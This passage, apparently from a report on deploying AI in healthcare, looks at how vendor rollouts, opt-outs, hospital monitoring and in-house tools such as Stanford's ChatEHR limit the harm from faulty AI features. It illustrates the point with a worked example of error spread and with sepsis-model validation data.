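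Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions without showing staff any alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. Once the hospitals relied on the AI, they could no longer provide a comparison group without it.

Published criticism probably did more to improve the model than customers' refusals, although the sequence of events can't prove that either contributed. Customers' freedom to choose also had a drawback, because it let them keep the original version. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still had it, while 95 were using the new one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined two county emergency departments that were still using the original in 2023. The model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases there, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

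Patients in those departments might have been safer if Epic had replaced the old model everywhere, as athenahealth does with its updates. But all four systems in the 2026 study had tuned the new version first, so their results don't show how well it would work if it came in an update without that tuning.

### How far one faulty update reaches

A worked example shows what can happen when a faulty feature reaches every customer at once. Suppose a vendor releases it to 170,000 clinicians, the number who could use athenahealth's new AI features in August, according to athenahealth (2026). Assume that:

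- each clinician sees 15 patients a day;
- they use the feature at 20 percent of visits, about the share that Wright and colleagues measured for Vanderbilt's scribe;
- 1 percent of its outputs contain a serious error;
- clinicians miss half of those errors.

The clinicians see 2.55 million patients a day and use the feature for 510,000 of them. It makes 5,100 serious errors a day, and the clinicians miss 2,550 of them. If the vendor takes ten days to find the fault, the clinicians miss 25,500 errors in total. If the vendor had started with 5 percent of users and found the fault in the same time, they would have missed 1,275.

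The error rate and the share missed are illustrations, not measurements of any product. A background feature with the same error rate would leave many more errors, 25,500 a day, if it ran at every visit and nobody checked it.

A small first release fully protects patients only if the vendor finds the fault about as quickly as it would in a full release. Suppose the vendor waits for 1,000 reports before it investigates, and clinicians report every error they catch. After a full release, the reports would arrive within half a day. With 5 percent of users, they would take about eight days. By then, clinicians would have missed about 1,000 errors in either case, because they miss as many as they catch. The small release helps only after that, when clinicians miss about 128 errors instead of 2,550 on each day the vendor spends on a repair. To get the full benefit, the vendor has to look for errors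 itself instead of waiting for reports.

### Meta's withdrawn image feature

Complaints can sometimes get a feature withdrawn without anyone leaving the product, as they did with Meta's Instagram image feature in July 2026. Axios reported that Meta hadn't notified the people whose likenesses became available. According to Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users, including its members, to opt out, and Creative Artists Agency, which represents celebrities, also objected.

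Some coverage, including WBUR's, called the tool "now-paused", but Dawn's *Meta is ditching its AI image generation feature after widespread backlash* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the feature had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available". Meta withdrew only the ability to tag public accounts and kept the rest of the image generator.

Meta's withdrawal of the feature protected everyone, including people who would never have found the opt-out setting. But Meta had announced what the feature did, anyone could see why it might be harmful, and its critics had famous clients. A faulty chart summary is much harder to campaign against. Each error is in one patient's confidential record, and a doctor who finds one can't tell whether it is rare or is happening in thousands of clinics.

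### Whether opting out was ever much of a safeguard

Sceptics can argue that default-on AI takes away very little protection, because so few people opt out. Only about 1 percent of Firefox users turned off all of the browser's AI. Customers also can't refuse a product over a fault they don't know about, and those with the fewest staff are the least likely to know.

Hospital data support this. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) examines how hospitals that use predictive AI check it. In 2024, 76 percent of those in larger systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals. The figures for monitoring after launch were 62 and 38 percent. The gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year, mostly because hospitals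 in larger systems improved.

Even customers who notice a fault can't reduce the total harm much by switching the feature off. In the worked example, suppose clinics that account for a tenth of the feature's use discover the fault after two days and turn the feature off. They avoid 255 missed errors a day for the remaining eight days. That makes 2,040, or 8 percent of the total, though the difference matters a great deal to their own patients.

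But a few customers can protect many others if their findings spread. One university's test of the sepsis model showed every other hospital what to look for. A clinic that never uses its off switch may therefore benefit when a better-equipped customer finds a fault and refuses the product, although the sceptics are right that the clinic's own switch does little for it. This protection is unreliable, since many hospitals were still using the original sepsis model four years after Michigan published its results.

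### What vendors could do instead

Vendors are best placed to stop a single fault from reaching everyone, because they can release features in stages. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends matching the test to the risk. For a narrow, low-risk change, a blinded comparison with the old version and a monitored rollout may be enough. For a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse, the vendor should test the feature where doctors will use it and decide in advance what results would make it withdraw the change.

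A vendor that monitors only one measure can also mistake a harmful change for an improvement. The same article describes a change to an AI model's instructions that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as judged by another AI, but also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model.

If the vendor chose the first clinics at random, the clinics still waiting would also be a fair comparison group. Volunteers are less useful for this comparison because they tend to be enthusiasts and may be better than most at working around faults.

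Vendors could also leave high-stakes functions off until a customer turns them on. Functions that queue a prescription or mark a test result as reviewed would be good candidates, because a mistake could hurt someone before anyone noticed. This would protect clinics that never open the settings, but it would also deprive them of useful warnings. If MetroHealth's results hold elsewhere, leaving sepsis alerts off could delay treatment. The vendor should compare the harm from a wrong output with the harm from having none, and ask the administrator to decide when it is unclear which is greater.

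The simplest substitute is an off switch that administrators can use immediately and that stays off after updates. Michigan could pause its alerts in 2020 because it had one. Wong, Cao and colleagues say health systems that use AI alerts are responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly, but a health system can meet that responsibility only if the vendor provides the switch.

Customers who switch the AI off also need another way to do its work. If Alder Street turned off its fax sorter, the faxes would have to go into a queue that somebody reads. The clinic could practise by turning the sorter off for one morning every few months, which would also show whether staff still knew how to file the faxes themselves.

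### What customers could do instead

Customers can negotiate notice before a new feature arrives and the right to delay it. A firm that waited 30 days, as Microsoft's deferred track allows, would never receive the faulty update in the worked example, because the vendor would find the fault on day ten. But this protection depends on other customers receiving the update first. If everyone negotiated the same delay, the fault would reach them all a month later.

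Notice is most useful to a customer that can test the feature before it is switched on. Epic offers hospitals free software, the AI Trust and Assurance Suite, for testing AI on their own patients and monitoring it afterwards. But Epic had more than 150 AI features in development for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so even a large hospital will have to choose which ones to test.

Most hospitals now do some monitoring of their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that in 2024 only 58.1 percent monitored their AI after launch. That figure seems to count hospitals that monitored all or most of their predictive models. Another 20 percent monitored at least a few, according to Chang and colleagues' data.

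Monitoring also takes patience. The same review describes an AI for diagnosing COVID-19 whose accuracy varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks without a lasting decline. A small hospital judging by one bad month might switch off a model that was working as well as ever, or dismiss a real fault as chance.

Hospitals could also pool their findings in a shared incident system. If the county emergency departments and Michigan had both reported to one, the departments might have learned of the sepsis model's weaknesses without following the research. Such a system would especially help small practices, which see too few errors to recognise a pattern.

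However, incident reports can't cover errors that nobody notices, and people don't report most of the errors they do notice. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at Stanford can rate each answer from the hospital's own AI tool with one click, but only about 5 percent of users give feedback. If clinicians in the worked example reported 5 percent of the errors they caught, the vendor would get about 128 reports a day from a full release but only about six from a first release to 5 percent of users. Six reports would be easy to overlook, which is another reason for the vendor to check samples itself.

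### Building the AI in-house

Stanford's tool, ChatEHR, goes further than any of these substitutes. It lets doctors ask questions about a patient's chart inside the health record, but Stanford controls the software and can choose among AI models from different companies. Stanford decides when to release a feature, who gets it and when to withdraw it.

The hospital introduced ChatEHR in stages, starting with 15 people in January 2025 and reaching about 150 by June. In September it opened the tool to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians, who had to watch a training video first. By the time of the report, 1,075 people had trained to use it.

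Shah and colleagues checked the tool's summaries against patients' records before and after the wider release. They looked for hallucinations (statements the record doesn't support) and inaccuracies (statements that contradict it).

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After wider release, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
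| Summaries with no more than one error of either kind | 44% | 50% |

These rates are high. Common mistakes in the pilot included putting events in the wrong order, confusing test results and attributing actions to the wrong person. The counts don't show how many errors could have harmed a patient, so they can't replace the 1 percent assumed in the worked example. But Stanford's leaders reviewed the pilot findings before approving the wider release. A hospital can measure an in-house tool's errors and decide whether to accept them, even if the tool is no more accurate than a vendor's.

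Stanford also runs seven automated tasks on the same platform, such as looking for patients who might benefit from hospice care. For each new task, staff prepare test cases with clinician-checked answers, and they repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. This is a good way to catch updates that make a tool worse in ways users might not notice. Early testing also showed that AI summaries for nurses changing shifts were a weak idea, because only one in eight was usable.

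The models for Stanford's chat tool cost only about $1,500 a month, but that excludes staff. The report has more than 50 authors, and the team includes software engineers, data scientists and clinicians. The report estimates that the tool saves about $2.2 million a year, assuming that every question saves ten minutes, which may be optimistic.

Alder Street can't build anything like this, but it could ask its vendor for the same kinds of figures that Stanford published: how many unsupported or inaccurate statements the average summary contains, how many summaries the vendor checked, and whether the error rate changed after the last update.
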